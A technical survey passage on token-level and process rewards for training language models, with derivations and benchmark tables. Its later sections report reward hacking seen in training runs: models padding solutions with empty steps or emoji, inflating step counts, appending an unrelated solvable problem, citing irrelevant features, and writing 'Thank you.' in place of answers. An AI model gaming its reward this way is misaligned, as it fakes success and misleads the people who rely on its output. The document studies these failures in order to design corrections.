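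| Method | Total reward | When it arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Score | At the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RS-PPO | Score | At every token | 27.5 | 19.2 |
| DDPO | Score plus DPO estimate | At the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | Score plus DPO estimate | After each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO | Score plus DPO estimate | At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |

RTO beats DDPO by 5.9 and 7.2 points, even though both have the same optimal policy. RTO and RS-PPO have different optimal policies but score within about a point of each other. Most of RTO's gain therefore seems to come from receiving rewards earlier, as Zhong and colleagues conclude. The comparison between PPO and RS-PPO is harder to interpret because ordinary PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while the RTO reward used a 1-billion-parameter one.

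This separates faster learning from a changed objective more clearly than the other methods in this section do. It also suggests using RS-PPO by default, since RS-PPO keeps nearly all of the gain without making the DPO model's errors part of the objective.

RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data, but the two had different total rewards, so this result does not separate the two effects. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred RTO in 67% of comparisons with PPO and 67% of comparisons with the version that had delayed rewards. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of timing, and each used only 100 samples.

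Zhong and colleagues also prove that token rewards can shorten the search for the best response. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that receives only a total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses. If the token rewards are log-probabilities under an ideal policy, they are never positive, so the running total never rises, and the learner can discard every continuation of a partial response whose total is already too low. If the ideal policy gives some response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, then $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ tries are enough. With two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, that means four tries instead of eight. The proof assumes exact token rewards, so it does not cover a DPO model whose token rewards contain errors.

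### Closeness to a teacher as the goal

If we drop the score from RTO and set $\beta_1 = \beta_2$, the reference model cancels and each token's reward is proportional to $\log \pi_{\text{dpo}} - \log \pi$. This is on-policy distillation, a method that has become common since 2025, with the DPO model as the teacher. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher's probabilities provide a reward for every token. For any teacher $\pi_T$, the rewards over a finished response add up to

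$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The average of this total over the student's responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. This method explicitly trains the student to match the teacher instead of optimizing the preference objective, so the student also inherits the teacher's flaws.

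Some developers may want to combine distillation with a preference reward. With weight $\lambda$ on the teacher term, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}} \; \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}} \; e^{R(x,y)/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

In the shop example, suppose a terse teacher gives "No", "Yes" and "Yes, until noon" probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, the optimal probability of the best response drops from 0.53 to 0.20 because the teacher's habits compete with the raters' preferences. The weights determine how much each counts.

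Training code can also credit each token only with its own log-ratio and ignore those of later tokens. This does not change the optimum for a student that can copy the teacher perfectly, because every log-ratio is zero when the two match. It can matter for a smaller student, because it ignores whether a token leads into text that the student cannot continue as the teacher would.

### Token weights inside the DPO loss

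Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use a finished DPO model to train a second model with a modified DPO loss. Let $\hat r_t$ be the frozen DPO model's reward for a token and $\rho_t$ the new policy's log-ratio for it. They multiply $\rho_t$ by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in preferred responses and by $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in rejected ones. Collecting terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TGDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta h(y_w) - \beta h(y_l) + G\big)\Big], \qquad G = \alpha\beta \sum_{t \,\in\, y_w,\, y_l} \hat r_t\, \rho_t$$

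Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of a whole response, as before, and the sum in $G$ runs over the tokens of both responses. The first part is the ordinary DPO loss. TGDPO adds $G$, which rewards the new policy for agreeing with an earlier DPO model. $G$ grows when the new policy raises the probability of tokens that the earlier model raised and lowers the probability of those it lowered, regardless of which response was preferred.

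This changes the optimum. Suppose raters prefer one response 88% of the time. DPO fits this with a gap of 2, which predicts 88% for one verdict and 12% for the other. If $G = 1$, TGDPO's formula gives 95% and 27%, which total more than 100%. Lowering the probability of tokens to which the old model gave low rewards, in both responses, can push both predictions towards 100%, so the loss can approach zero however much the raters disagree. The resulting policy may not match the one that the raters' preferences imply.

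The derivation has other gaps. Zhu and colleagues optimize each token for its immediate reward, with partial responses drawn from a fixed distribution. This matches the original objective if the immediate reward is already an advantage and every weight equals one, but TGDPO's weights vary. They also drop a term that depends on the pair but not on the policy, arguing that it doesn't change where the sigmoid is highest. That is true for a single pair with a single verdict, but in a sum over many pairs, the dropped term changes how strongly each pair counts. The same argument would imply that the margin in SimPO, another preference loss, has no effect, yet developers tune it.

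In the experiments, each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. The table shows win rates for DPO, followed by TGDPO:

| Model and ranking model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 → 43.9 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 37.5 → 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 42.5 | 36.2 → 40.5 | 46.3 → 45.0 |
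| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 → 35.8 | 23.2 → 25.4 | 29.4 → 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 → 43.0 | 26.4 → 30.7 | 43.1 → 46.9 |

TGDPO's largest gains over DPO are 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.3 on Arena-Hard and 7.5 on MT-Bench, but it does worse in one of the twelve comparisons. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are not length-controlled, so longer answers may explain some of the gain on that benchmark.

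It is also unclear why the weights have so large an effect. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\hat r_t$ from a DPO model with $\beta = 0.01$, the published formula gives a token whose probability has doubled a weight of only 1.0035. Small deviations from 1 can add up over hundreds of tokens, or the code may rescale the rewards.

Zhu and colleagues emphasize that TGDPO's loss falls faster and that the model still performs well when training continues until the loss levels off. Training that long lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 41.7% to 30.7% for DPO and from 39.8% to 4.6% for SimPO, while TGDPO reached 43.9%. This stability is useful in practice, but the faster drop in loss doesn't show that TGDPO learns the preferences faster, because an increase in $G$ also lowers the loss.

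They also call TGDPO robust, because token rewards from a much weaker DPO model reduced its AlpacaEval score by only 1.1 points. Switching from DPO to SimPO token rewards had a much larger effect, raising TGDPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.8% to 26.9% when it started from a model without preference training.

Yang and colleagues avoid using the size of the DPO rewards at all. Their method, SePO, uses them only to pick tokens, and then compares the average log-probability of the selected tokens in the two responses:

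$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SePO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigg[\log \sigma\bigg(\frac{\gamma}{|S_w|}\sum_{t \in S_w} \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{t \in S_l} \log \pi(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\bigg)\bigg]$$

$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the selected tokens, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. An error in a DPO reward matters only if it changes the selection. But the loss has no reference model and leaves out most tokens, so the averages don't add up to a sequence reward and its optimum differs from the original one.

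Leaving tokens out of training seems to help when the data are poor. With an older, lower-quality preference dataset, SePO raised LLaMA2-Chat-13B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 12.0% to 13.6%, while DPO lowered it to 10.6%. SePO did less well in mathematics and code, where it came first in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

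### A divergence term at every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, change how far the policy moves at each token without using a second model's rewards. Their method, TDPO, starts from the question of which next token is best if the reference model writes the rest of the response. The answer under a KL penalty is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)/\beta}$$

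where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the expected reward when the reference model continues. The original optimum uses $Q^*$ instead, which assumes that the improved policy continues.

The difference can reverse which answer is more likely. Consider a version of the shop example in which "No" has a reward of 1.6 and $\beta = 0.1$. After "Yes", the reference model stops with probability 0.6, for a reward of 1, and adds "until noon" with probability 0.4, for a reward of 2. The average reward after "Yes" is therefore 1.4, so TDPO's target policy gives "No" a probability of 88%. The original optimum would nearly always add "until noon" after "Yes", which raises the value of "Yes" to 1.91 and its probability to 96%.

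The first version of the loss, TDPO1, replaces DPO's implicit score $\beta h(y)$ with

$$\beta h(y) + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. At each position, the added term makes the token reward average zero under the reference model, as the reference model's advantages do. With unlimited comparisons, fitting this score to the preferences gives the policy built on $Q_{\text{ref}}$, so TDPO1 does not share DPO's optimum unless responses are one token long.

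TDPO2 halves the divergence terms and blocks the gradient through the term for the preferred response. Its updates still pull the policy towards the reference model even when its predictions match the raters' preferences exactly, so it adds a penalty as well as changing the target.

On a dialogue dataset, Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy and entropy, which reflects how varied the responses are. DPO had an accuracy of 59.4% and an entropy of 3.2, compared with 60.1% and 4.7 for TDPO1 and 67.3% and 4.9 for TDPO2. The accuracy gain has not carried over well to other tests. Zhu and colleagues found TDPO within about one point of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in all four of their setups. Zhong and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and none on style-controlled Arena-Hard. Neither group measured diversity, which was a large part of TDPO's purpose.

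### Token rewards from right and wrong answers

Log-ratios can also come from a model trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect instead of on preferences. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) train a language model $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(\beta h_\phi(y))$ predicts whether a response $y$ is correct, where $h_\phi$ is the model's log-ratio against the reference model. The log-ratio of each step then serves as a step reward, without any step labels. They call the trained model an implicit process reward model (PRM).

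Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after $t$ steps satisfies

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{h_\phi(y)}\big]$$

This is a soft average of the model's own scores, which lies between their ordinary average and their maximum. The paper describes it more loosely as an exact expectation of the outcome reward. If half of the continuations score 0.2 and half score −0.2, the soft average is 0.17 at the paper's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, although the ordinary average is zero. As with DPO, the identity holds even for an untrained model, so it isn't evidence of learning.

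In DPO, any constant for the prompt cancels when two responses are compared, but training on outcome labels requires each score to be positive for a correct response and negative for a wrong one. If half of the reference model's responses to a prompt are correct, their total probability can at most double, so their average log-ratio is at most $\log 2$. With $\beta = 0.05$, their average score is then at most 0.035, which is a predicted chance of success of about 51%. The scores of wrong responses can fall without limit, so the scores can still separate right from wrong, but they can't give accurate probabilities of success.

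*AgentRM* (2025) applies the same idea to agents, fitting the log-ratio to a progress score with a squared-error loss. If every progress score is zero or higher and some are positive, no language model can fit them all, because raising some probabilities means lowering others.

Yuan and colleagues tested their model by having it choose among 64 solutions to each math problem. It did better than a method that labels steps by sampling many continuations, which needed about 39 times as much computation to collect its data. Adding step labels to the training data didn't improve the results further. This is good evidence that the scores help to select solutions, but selection doesn't push a policy to exploit errors in the scores.

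In reinforcement learning, the implicit rewards over a finished response add up to $\beta h_\phi(y)$, the reward model's estimate of correctness. If a program also checks the final answer, the training objective counts the outcome twice, once through the check and once through the estimate. Two correct solutions can then receive different total rewards, so the policy learns to favour the kind the reward model scores higher.

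*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that keeps updating the reward model during training, using outcome labels for the policy's new responses. These updates can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. But they also change the objective, so a guarantee for one version of the reward model does not cover the whole run.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, criticize implicit PRMs because outcome labels constrain only the total and leave its division among the steps nearly free. Their alternative, IPVRM, trains the score of every partial response to predict the final outcome. With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, they compared it with an implicit PRM and a DPO reward model:

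| Reward model | Finding wrong steps (F1 on ProcessBench) | Choosing among full solutions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 |

The three methods differ much more in finding wrong steps than in choosing among full solutions, as we would expect if the older methods learned reasonable total rewards but divided them badly. IPVRM's better scores also helped in GRPO training, where average accuracy over eight attempts was 16.3%, compared with 14.0% with the DPO reward model. We can't tell from this comparison whether the gain came from faster learning or a changed objective, because Gao and colleagues changed the reward model without holding the total reward fixed.

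Using IPVRM's scores directly as token rewards would also be risky. Training fits the average log-ratio per token, but the differences in score between successive partial responses add up to the total log-ratio. If two responses had the same positive average, the longer one would therefore earn more reward, in proportion to its length. Gao and colleagues use the differences to estimate advantages, alongside a checked final answer, rather than simply adding them to the reward.

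## Why does adding up step scores reward padding, and which corrections work?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be correct. PRMs often do well at picking the best of several finished solutions. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and the model being trained may learn to exploit the scores.

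One cause is simple addition. Suppose that a solution has $K$ steps, that step $k$ has the score $s_k$, and that training adds every score, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the reward for a correct answer. The added return is then

$$F(x,y) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

This total differs between responses, so it fails the added-return test. It also grows with every extra step that scores above zero, even if the step contributes nothing to the solution. A step with no content can easily score above zero because it only has to avoid looking wrong.

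The KL penalty limits padding only if the reference model rarely pads. Suppose the reference model adds an empty step with probability $q$ at each opportunity, and the PRM gives each empty step the score $s$. Under the optimal policy, adding an empty step to a response makes it $q\,e^{\alpha s/\beta}$ times as likely. If this factor is above 1, each added empty step raises the response's probability, up to the length limit. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $s = 0.9$, this happens unless $q$ is below about 1 in 8,100. Even with $s = 0.12$, it happens unless $q$ is below 0.30.

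### Empty steps with a return of 146

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. A correct answer earned 5 points, PRM scores had a weight of 1, and $\beta$ was 0.1.

They trained their PRM on automatic labels. For each step of a sampled solution, a language model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer. An empty step after sound work therefore usually counts as correct, because a continuation can still reach the right answer.

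| Reward during training | Accuracy, most likely token each time (%) | Accuracy, random sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correct answer + learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Correct answer + PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correct answer + normalized PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
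| Correct answer + normalized PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Correct answer + PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correct answer + PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correct answer + PRM scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

With raw PRM scores, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one epoch (one pass through the training questions), less than half that of the untrained model, and it fell further after that. The other runs lasted five epochs.

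One sample shows that the model had learned to pad its responses. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with steps such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96), which name a task without doing it. Later steps were single words such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13), or an emoji (0.20). The return was 146.42. No step can earn more than 1 and a correct answer earns only 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps. Even at 0.12 each, 42 empty steps earn more than a correct answer.

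Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by editing correct solutions by hand. When they added lines such as "Step done." at the end or repeated a step from the middle, the total PRM score rose far above the original's. Normalizing the scores (subtracting their average and dividing by their spread) delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A step that scores above average still earns a positive reward after normalization, so the model can gain by writing more easy steps.

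### Padding under a bounded reward

Capping the total does not remove every reason to pad. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward that cannot exceed 1:

$$0.6\,v + 0.4\,\frac{c}{K}$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the PRM judges the solution correct overall and 0 if not, and $c$ is the number of steps it marks as correct. The model can still raise the fraction $c/K$ by splitting easy work into smaller pieces. If a solution has one bad step out of five, the fraction is 0.8. Splitting the four good steps into nineteen raises the fraction to 0.95 and increases the reward by 0.06, although the mistake is still there.

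Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. At training step 80, the model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer, including steps that stated, for example, that a numeral represents a number in base $b$. Of the four reward designs they compared, this design led to the lowest accuracy.

They also trained with only the overall verdict as the reward, and the model learned a cruder trick. After failing at the actual problem, it added an unrelated one that it could solve, and the PRM gave the whole response a perfect score. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Strict format rules stopped this by allowing one final answer and nothing after it.

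A model can pad an explanation without making it longer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain an access-control program's decisions by citing the request features that led to each one. They could compute exactly which features mattered. One of their imperfect rewards depended only on whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features could never lower it. After 150 training steps, this reward stood at 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation late in training, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision. The word count was not unusual, so a length penalty would probably not have helped. Training on the exact reward, which also penalizes irrelevant citations, raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

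### Answers of one step or none

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that summing step scores can also make a model write too little. Their method, PURE, trains on PRM scores with or without checked answers. They first tried plain sums on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The model had learned to write preliminary thoughts, which scored well, and to avoid the solution, where it could make mistakes.

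A different mistake taught the model to pack its whole answer into one step. To reduce noise, training code usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the same baseline once from each response's total is harmless. But in one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step at every step, so responses with more steps lost more. Suppose every response earns 0.8 in total and the others have eight steps each, so the baseline is 0.1 per step. An eight-step response is left with 0, and a one-step response with 0.7. They fixed this with a baseline that does not depend on how many steps a response has.

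Rahman and colleagues also ended up with single-step solutions, using a method in which each of a solution's $K$ steps earns $1/K$ if correct and $-1/K$ if not. They attribute this to the division by $K$. But the rewards of a fully correct solution add up to 1 regardless of the number of steps, so division alone does not favor short solutions. The method also subtracts the average reward over all steps of all responses from each step's reward, which is the same mistake as in PURE's single-step case. If a one-step and a ten-step solution are both fully correct, their step-based advantages at the start are +3.2 and −3.2, respectively.

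Some of Cheng and colleagues' models stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened in every run that relied on their PRM alone. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without access to what follows. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score.

### What common corrections do to the total

A small example makes the corrections easier to compare. Take a correct solution with the step scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, two padded copies with six empty steps added at the end, and a wrong solution with the scores 0.95 and 0.3. The table shows the total added reward of each, leaving out the reward for a correct answer:

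| Reward for steps | Correct solution | Padded, empty steps score 0.6 | Padded, empty steps score 0.9 | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.3 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 1.25 |
| Sum, minus 0.5 per step | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Only scores below 0.8 count, as penalties (Clip) | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Differences between neighboring scores (Delta) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
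| Lowest score | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Scores minus their average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed penalty per step reduces the gain from padding, but an empty step still raises the total if it scores above the penalty. Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length itself, but padding still raises the average if the empty steps score above it. In Gao and colleagues' tests with edited solutions, length penalties and averaging each still gave some kinds of repetition higher scores than the original solution.

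Developers can also penalize the number of tokens. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that adding a length term to the reward lowered task performance at every weight tested, whereas multiplying the reward by a length factor let performance keep improving. A plausible reason is that with an added term, a short wrong answer can get a higher reward than a long correct one. With multiplication, a wrong answer that starts with a reward of 0 stays at 0 however short it is. By design, both methods change the optimal policy, since they make shorter answers part of the goal.

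### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections of their own. Clip gives step $k$ the reward

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses points. The total is therefore never positive, and padding can at best leave it unchanged.

But the total still differs between responses, so Clip changes the optimal policy. It favors solutions in which no step scores below the threshold, and short solutions have fewer steps that could. With $\beta = 0.1$, a sound but unusual step that scores 0.2 below the threshold makes a response about seven times less likely. Clip is safer without a KL penalty. If a correct answer earns 5 points, a correct solution can score lower than a wrong one only if its penalties total at least 5 points, and the penalty for each step is at most $\eta$.

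Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

These rewards add up to $s_1$, the score of the first step, so padding after that step can't change the total. A different first step can. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the first step's score from 0.58 to 0.98 multiplies a response's odds by about 55. In the table, the wrong solution has the highest Delta total because its first step scores 0.95. The 5 points for a correct answer would easily outweigh this lead.

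In practice, Delta teaches the model about later steps as well as the first, because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward and ignores earlier ones. Gao and colleagues prove that the differences from step $k$ onward add up to $s_k$, so PPO pushes every step except the last towards a high score of its own.

Under Delta, the reward for step $k$ contains $-s_{k+1}$, so a better next step lowers that reward. PPO leaves out this loss when it evaluates the next step, because it ignores earlier rewards. Ignoring them is correct when a step cannot affect earlier rewards, as is normally the case, but under Delta it means that PPO isn't maximizing the total $s_1$.

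As a result, Delta leaves a small incentive to keep writing. The last step gets no credit from the PRM, while every other step gets credit for its own score. So wherever the model could finish, writing another high-scoring step instead gives a return up to 1 point higher. Gao and colleagues nevertheless report that training with Delta was stable.

The two corrections prevented the collapse but added little beyond that. Gao and colleagues trained six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with both corrections and compared them with models trained on correct answers alone. On MATH, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points when the model always chose the most likely token, and rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points with random sampling.

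### Counting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues noticed a mismatch between selection and training. When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. When they use the same PRM for training, they add the scores up. PURE uses the lowest score in training too:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min(s_1, \dots, s_K)\big]$$

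To fit this into ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_k = \frac{e^{-s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-s_j/\tau}}\; s_k$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all other steps get a reward of zero. Cheng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$, which is close to this limit: for scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the three rewards add up to 0.202. All steps up to and including the worst one get credit for its score, and later steps get almost none.

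Extra steps can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so padding no longer increases the return. When training uses PRM scores alone, the minimum replaces the original objective. When training also uses checked answers, the minimum adds a return that differs between responses, so it still changes the optimal policy. Using the minimum also penalizes long solutions whenever the PRM makes mistakes. If each sound step has an independent 5% chance of wrongly getting a low score, 40% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct twenty-step solutions contain at least one such score.

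In the experiments, the minimum worked much better than the sum. These are average accuracies on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Sum of PRM scores, at step 80 | about 30 |
| Checked answers only | 48.3 |
| Lowest PRM score only | 49.3 |
| Lowest PRM score, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

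The figures for checked answers and for the lowest score come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect the later failure of the run on PRM scores alone. Around step 270, that run's PRM reward kept rising while its share of correct answers fell sharply. The last row's lead also comes almost entirely from one small benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, it averages 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for checked answers only. With Qwen2.5-7B, though, the combined reward led on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

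Checking some answers did not prevent every run from collapsing. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, Qwen2.5-7B began at step 361 to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the correct answer. Neither the answer checker nor the PRM penalized these responses, and training collapsed four steps later. Filtering for such responses and giving them a reward of zero did not help much, because the model learned kinds of repetition that the filter couldn't detect.

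### Credit up to the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to mark the first mistake in each wrong solution instead of scoring steps. GRPO would give every token in a wrong solution the same negative advantage, but Cliff gives it only to the tokens from the mistake onward. The tokens before the mistake get $\lambda$ times the advantage of a correct solution. Cliff then shifts all advantages so that they average zero over the tokens of all responses to the prompt.

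If $\lambda$ is positive, a model can earn more reward by delaying its mistake, for example by restating the problem at length. Han and colleagues therefore set $\lambda = 0$. They also treat responses that exceed the length limit as wrong from the first token.

The final shift can bring back some of this reward. Suppose four correct solutions have 100 tokens each, and four wrong ones have 300 tokens each, with the first mistake after token 100. The advantages are +1 for tokens in correct solutions, 0 for tokens before a mistake and −1 for tokens after it, so the average over all tokens is −0.25. Subtracting this average gives the tokens before the mistakes an advantage of +0.25. That advantage would be negative if all eight solutions had the same length.

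The method also depends on marking the right place. When Han and colleagues gave the second model a correct solution for reference, it placed its marks an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from those of human experts, depending on which model they used.

### Making every total equal

Only the correction in the last row of the table passes the added-return test. It comes from work on exploration bonuses, which reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) introduced Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which turns any such bonus into one that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. GRM takes back every added reward exactly once, at a later step. A designer can choose to do this after a fixed delay for each reward or for all of them at the end.

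Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt GRM to PRM scores. Without discounting, their version gives each step

$$r_k = s_k - \bar{s}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j$$

These rewards sum to zero for every response, regardless of its length or the PRM's quality. By the added-return test, adding them does not change the optimal policy, whether or not training uses a KL penalty.

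But the average $\bar{s}$ includes the scores of later steps. GRM originally required that every reward be taken back only after it is given, and the 2026 version drops this condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a similar condition, that no step's reward may depend on later actions, as essential to an earlier method's guarantee.

The condition matters as soon as training credits each step only with the rewards from that step onward, as PPO does. From step $k$ onward, the rewards add up to

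$$\sum_{j=k}^{K} (s_j - \bar{s}) = (k-1)\,\bar{s} - \sum_{j=1}^{k-1} s_j$$

When the model writes step $k$, the earlier scores are fixed, but it can still change $\bar{s}$, the average score of the whole response. From the second step on, PPO therefore trains the model to raise that average, which again rewards empty steps that score above it.

If training instead subtracts the total of all step scores at the last step, the rewards from step $k$ onward add up to the negative of the total score before step $k$. Nothing the model writes from then on can change this sum, so the scores don't favor any continuation, padded or not. They can help only by improving PPO's value estimates. If training gives every token in a response the same credit, as GRPO usually does, these rewards have no effect because they add up to zero.

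### Correcting only the harmful rewards

GRM makes step rewards cancel even when they would do no harm. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, which adjusts the added rewards only when they would change which action is best. In the 2026 version for language models, a correct answer earns 1. If step rewards would raise a wrong solution's total reward to that of the best correct solution or higher, ADOPS lowers the total just enough to keep it below. If a correct solution collects less step reward than the best correct one, ADOPS adds the difference.

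This meets the condition for right-or-wrong rewards without a KL penalty, so the set of optimal policies stays the same. ADOPS requires the trainer to know how much step reward the best correct solution can collect. In practice, the trainer has to estimate this from sampled responses.

The guarantee does not hold with a KL penalty. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model assigns equal probability to a correct and a wrong response. Without step rewards, the optimal policy makes the correct response about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. With ADOPS, their total rewards can be so close that the optimal policy makes them almost equally likely.

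### An audit of 84,000 solutions

In the 2026 paper, Forbes and colleagues tested how often step rewards favor the wrong solution. They used the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from many subjects, with a label of +1 or −1 for each step. For each question, they added the step rewards to the reward for a correct answer and checked which solutions had the highest total. The table gives shares of all solutions:

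| Step rewards | Correct, highest total (%) | Correct, passed over (%) | Wrong, highest total (%) | Wrong, not highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |

With raw labels, 10.6% of solutions had the highest total for their question, and 3 in 10 of those were wrong. Another 44.8% of solutions were correct but did not have the highest total. Many of these may have scored below another correct solution that had more steps, but they still count as errors because all correct solutions should tie for first place.

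Delta passes over very few correct solutions but ranks more wrong ones first than the raw labels do, partly because of the size of the rewards. The first step's label is +1 or −1, so a good first step is worth 2 more than a bad one, while a correct answer earns only 1. A wrong solution with a good first step can therefore beat a correct one with a bad first step. This could not happen with Gao and colleagues' weights, where a correct answer earns 5 and first-step scores differ by at most 1.

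Questions without any correct solution probably also inflate Delta's figure. Forbes and colleagues compare each solution with the highest positive total for its question. Every wrong solution totals zero under GRM, so none can set that maximum, but under Delta a wrong solution with a good first step totals 1 and can set it even when the question has no correct solution.

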